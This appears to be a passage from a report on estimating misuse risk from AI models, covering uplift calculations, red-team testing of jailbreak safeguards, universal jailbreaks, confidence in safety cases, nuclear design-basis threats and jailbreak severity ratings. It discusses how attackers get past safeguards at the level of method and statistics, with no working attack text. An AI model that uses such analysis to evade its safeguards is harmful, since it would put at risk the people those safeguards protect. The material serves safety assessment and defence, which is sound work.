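The developer calculates R with p_post and again with p_none, the probability of success when the developer has not released the model. The difference is the harm that the model adds, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift. (Their printed formula for the case without the model contains p_pre, which looks like a misprint.)

In an invented example, attackers make 20 attempts a year, a successful attempt kills 1,000 people, and evading the safeguards takes three quarters of an attacker's time. An attacker then achieves as much in 40 weeks with the safeguarded model as in 10 weeks with the unguarded one.

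| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with the unguarded model | Success with the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 25% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 40 weeks | 5% | 1% | 20% | 2% |
| All | 100% | 0.075% | 1.89% | 0.125% |

The expected number of deaths per year is 15 without the model, 378 with the unguarded model and 25 with the safeguarded one. The safeguards reduce the added harm from 363 deaths a year to 10. All 10 come from the most patient 5% of attackers. If 10% were that patient and fewer gave up after four weeks, the added harm would be 20 deaths a year, even though the safeguards would be just as hard to evade.

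### Estimates that take the place of the operational profile

For a reactor, one distribution describes the demands. In the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, five inputs share that role.

| Input | What it describes | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Set of harmful requests | What attackers ask about | A route to harm that the experts overlooked |
| Number of attempts per year (a) | How often attackers appear | News of a jailbreak, or a more capable model |
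| Time attackers will spend (f) | How long each attacker keeps going | Attackers with stronger motives |
| Requests per unit of time (Q) | How fast each attacker makes demands | Attackers who automate their work |
| The red team's methods, which determine E(r) | How attackers try to get past the safeguards | A method that no tester tried |

The last input is the most important departure from the reactor method. Test demands for a reactor have to follow the same distribution as the demands in use. The red team only has to be at least as good at evading the safeguards as real attackers are, so nobody has to predict which attack people will choose. Clymer and colleagues give the testers several advantages to make it likely that the red team is at least this good. Testers may start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs answers in a particular order. Testers also receive a score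 for every answer they submit, and can buy jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them. If these advantages are large enough, E(r) will be too low and the estimate of harm too high, which errs on the side of safety.

The other four inputs still require a prediction, and most of the evidence for them is expert opinion. Clymer and colleagues list "expert assessment" as the only evidence that the set of requests is representative. They list the same evidence for the model's parameters and for the claim that its six simplifying assumptions are conservative. They admit that some of those assumptions are false.

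### Where the argument could break

The imaginary developer promises to improve its safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk will exceed the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In the simulation, attackers partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed an unguarded model allows. In their example, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because causing this kind of harm takes a novice months of work. The one-month period is an arbitrary stand-in for the time a real developer would need.

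The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which is doubtful if somebody publishes it. The month also starts only when the developer notices the problem. Clymer and colleagues recognise that many more people can look for jailbreaks after release, so their red team keeps working and watches the internet for new methods.

Attackers could still find a universal jailbreak before the testers do. Suppose ten testers work 40 hours a week and need 300 hours each, on average, to find one. A thousand attackers work 10 hours a week and need 3,000 hours each. If different people's hours can be added together, the testers find 1.3 jailbreaks a week and the attackers 3.3, so the attackers are first 71% of the time. The safety case claims that testers are more competent on average than novice attackers. That would be true here, since each tester is ten times as fast, but the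 attackers would still usually be first.

The calculation covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to show separately that the model cannot add much risk by helping anyone else, such as a well-funded group with its own scientists. For the most capable models, this may be harder to show than any claim about novices.

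The argument also doesn't cover fast attacks. Clymer and colleagues say that a month is too slow if a jailbreak could lead to large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats to future work. These threats probably include some cyberattacks. The argument is weaker for types of harm that can be caused in many ways, because no set of requests will represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially easy to get answered, since attackers who fail on these would probably fail on the rest.

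The assumption that attempts are independent is false once attackers share a jailbreak, but this matters less here than in the calculation for failure-free tests. Expected values add up whether or not events are independent, so twenty attempts with a 0.125% chance of success each produce an average of 0.025 successes a year, even if they all depend on the same jailbreak. Sharing a jailbreak does make several disasters in one year more likely, without changing the average.

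### Confidence in the argument as a whole

A safety case can be wrong even if its arithmetic is right, so assurance specialists have asked how confident anyone should be in its conclusion. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to express this confidence as a number. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, to an argument that a model was not capable enough to help with cyberattacks. They found the numbers difficult to justify, but also found that producing them can improve the safety case.

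Barrett and colleagues used a Delphi process, in which experts give separate estimates and then revise them after seeing one another's reasons, to make the estimates easier to reproduce. Language models played all the experts. This makes the procedure transparent, but the estimates could still be wrong because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, are more sceptical of current practice. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they compare AI safety frameworks with the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. Critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems, and they argue that everyday methods do not scale to that level. They also worry that AI developers draw the system boundary too narrowly. For misuse safeguards, a wide enough boundary would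 include the market for replacement accounts.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral training centre for safe AI, also argues that AI developers should learn from safety engineering. It re-examines how they build safety cases about alignment, and its case study combines a deceptive model with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, so it is only indirectly relevant to human attackers.

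The best argument for using numbers is that they let other people check a judgement, as Littlewood and Strigini argued about attack probabilities. In the example with 20 attempts a year, a critic can see that the result depends entirely on the most patient 5% of attackers and can ask how anyone knows that the share is not 10%. Saying that the safeguards deter most attackers would also be true, but it would give the critic nothing to check.

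But the calculated risk may be much smaller than the risk that the calculation is wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the safeguards in the example do not work at all, perhaps because someone has a secret universal jailbreak. The expected harm is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 363, or about 28 deaths a year instead of 10. About two thirds of that harm comes from the 5% chance, which is not based on any test. The safety case of Clymer and colleagues also depends on eleven separate claims at its lowest level. An assessor who is 95% sure of each, and treats them as independent, can be only 57% sure that all eleven are true. If one is false, the argument no longer shows that the harm is below the threshold, although it may still be.

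This is a strong reason not to present "10 deaths a year" as a finding, but a weaker reason not to build the model, because the developer can still use it to see which estimates matter most and to decide when to act. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that choosing cautious values for every parameter could "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit.

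### The attacker in nuclear security

Nuclear power stations must be able to defeat the attackers described in a design basis threat, which the regulator writes. Operators do not use a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for deliberate attacks. US regulations describe well-trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. The regulations also cover vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The exact numbers and equipment are secret. Mock attackers test each station's guards at least once every three years.

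Analysts can still calculate the probability that the station stops an attack. They multiply the chance that the guards reach the attackers in time by the chance that the guards then win the fight. If each is 90%, the station stops 81% of attacks. Analysts do this for the route on which the attackers have the best chance, so they do not have to guess how often attackers will use each route. They leave the probability that an attack happens to the intelligence services and do not include it in the result.

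Unlike a pfd claim, a claim based on a design basis threat holds whatever the attackers do, provided they have no more people, weapons or inside help than the threat description allows. It does not cover stronger attackers. US rules do not require a nuclear station's operator to defend it against an enemy state, because that is the government's responsibility. The regulator made the description more demanding after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because the old one no longer covered the attackers people worried about.

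The novice with less than $30,000 is a design basis threat for an AI model, although Clymer and colleagues do not use the term. Someone attacking an AI model is harder to describe than people who storm a power station, who usually get one chance and cannot hand a successful attack to someone else. A person looking for a jailbreak can try thousands of times and then publish the result for people with no skill. The description therefore has to specify how much effort the attacker can make and whose discoveries they can use.

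### Ratings for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a rating system to help developers decide how seriously to take a jailbreak once someone finds it. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. Judging by these criteria, the system measures severity, not the likelihood that a safeguard will fail. Ease of deployment may affect how many people use a jailbreak, but it is a property of a jailbreak that somebody has already found.

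An early draft of a similar scale from Anthropic, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, shows how such a rating can work. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which it works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
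- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain it.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but cannot lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically level 0.

Discoverability is the closest to a likelihood. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. But the score reflects how likely attackers are to obtain one known jailbreak, whereas a pfd also includes failures that nobody has found yet. If a safeguard has no known jailbreaks, there is nothing to rate, so the scale cannot distinguish a safeguard that withstood 10,000 hours of attack from one that nobody has tested.

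Like a pfd, the rating depends on the surroundings. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw. Today the same behaviour from the model would be at level 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

### A defensible claim for a filter stack

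A developer whose filters blocked 3,000 harmful requests in testing might want to claim, with 95% confidence, that they fail on fewer than one harmful request in 1,000. A claim that attackers cannot invalidate just by changing their requests would have to describe the attacker, as a design basis threat does. It could read as follows:

> An attacker with jailbreaking experience works alone for up to 100 hours with $30,000, ordinary paid accounts and all public information about the safeguards, but no inside help. With 95% confidence, this attacker has less than a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that gets detailed answers to at least 75% of the requests in a specified test set. The claim applies to the current model and safeguards for 90 days. It ends early if anyone finds a universal jailbreak for this model or a closely related one, if the developer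 changes the model, safeguards or access rules, if monitoring shows attackers with greater resources than this one, or if new tests show that fewer answers are enough to cause serious harm.

The evidence for this claim could come from 29 testers who match the description and work separately for 100 hours each. If each tester's true chance of success were 10% or more, the probability that all 29 would fail would be at most 0.9^29, or 4.7%. This is the same formula as for failure-free tests, but each test is now one person's whole attack. The calculation therefore allows for testers who learn from refusals and change their approach, and it doesn't assume that the chance of success stays the same from hour to hour.

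| | Claim per request | Claim about a specified attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One demand | One harmful request | One person's attack, up to 100 hours |
| Failure | One forbidden answer | A universal jailbreak |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Evidence | About 3,000 blocked requests | 29 failed attacks, or 2,900 hours |
| Condition on the tests | Same mix of requests as in use | Testers at least as capable as the attacker |
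| Attackers who learn from refusals | Can make the claim false | Already included, up to 100 hours |

The bound of one in 10 is per attacker, and one attacker can make thousands of requests in 100 hours, so it can't be compared directly with a per-request bound of one in 1,000. It is still a modest assurance. If 20 such attackers appeared within the 90 days, the claim would allow two successes on average, and an 88% chance of at least one if the attackers worked independently. The first success would end the claim only if the developer learned of it.

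The developer would need 299 testers, or about 30,000 hours of work, to lower the bound to 1%. Anthropic's paid test of its Constitutional Classifiers prototype had 183 active participants, and none of them produced a universal jailbreak that counted. The same formula therefore gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that a similar person would produce one in a similar amount of time. The participants spent far less than 100 hours each on average, so this bound is weak evidence about someone prepared to work that long. It also excludes the attack that succeeded because of a deployment error.

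The 90-day period is a matter of judgement. New jailbreaking methods keep appearing, and a period that is reasonable for one model may be too long for another. A developer could extend the claim by repeating the test with new people, who would use whatever methods had become public since the last test.
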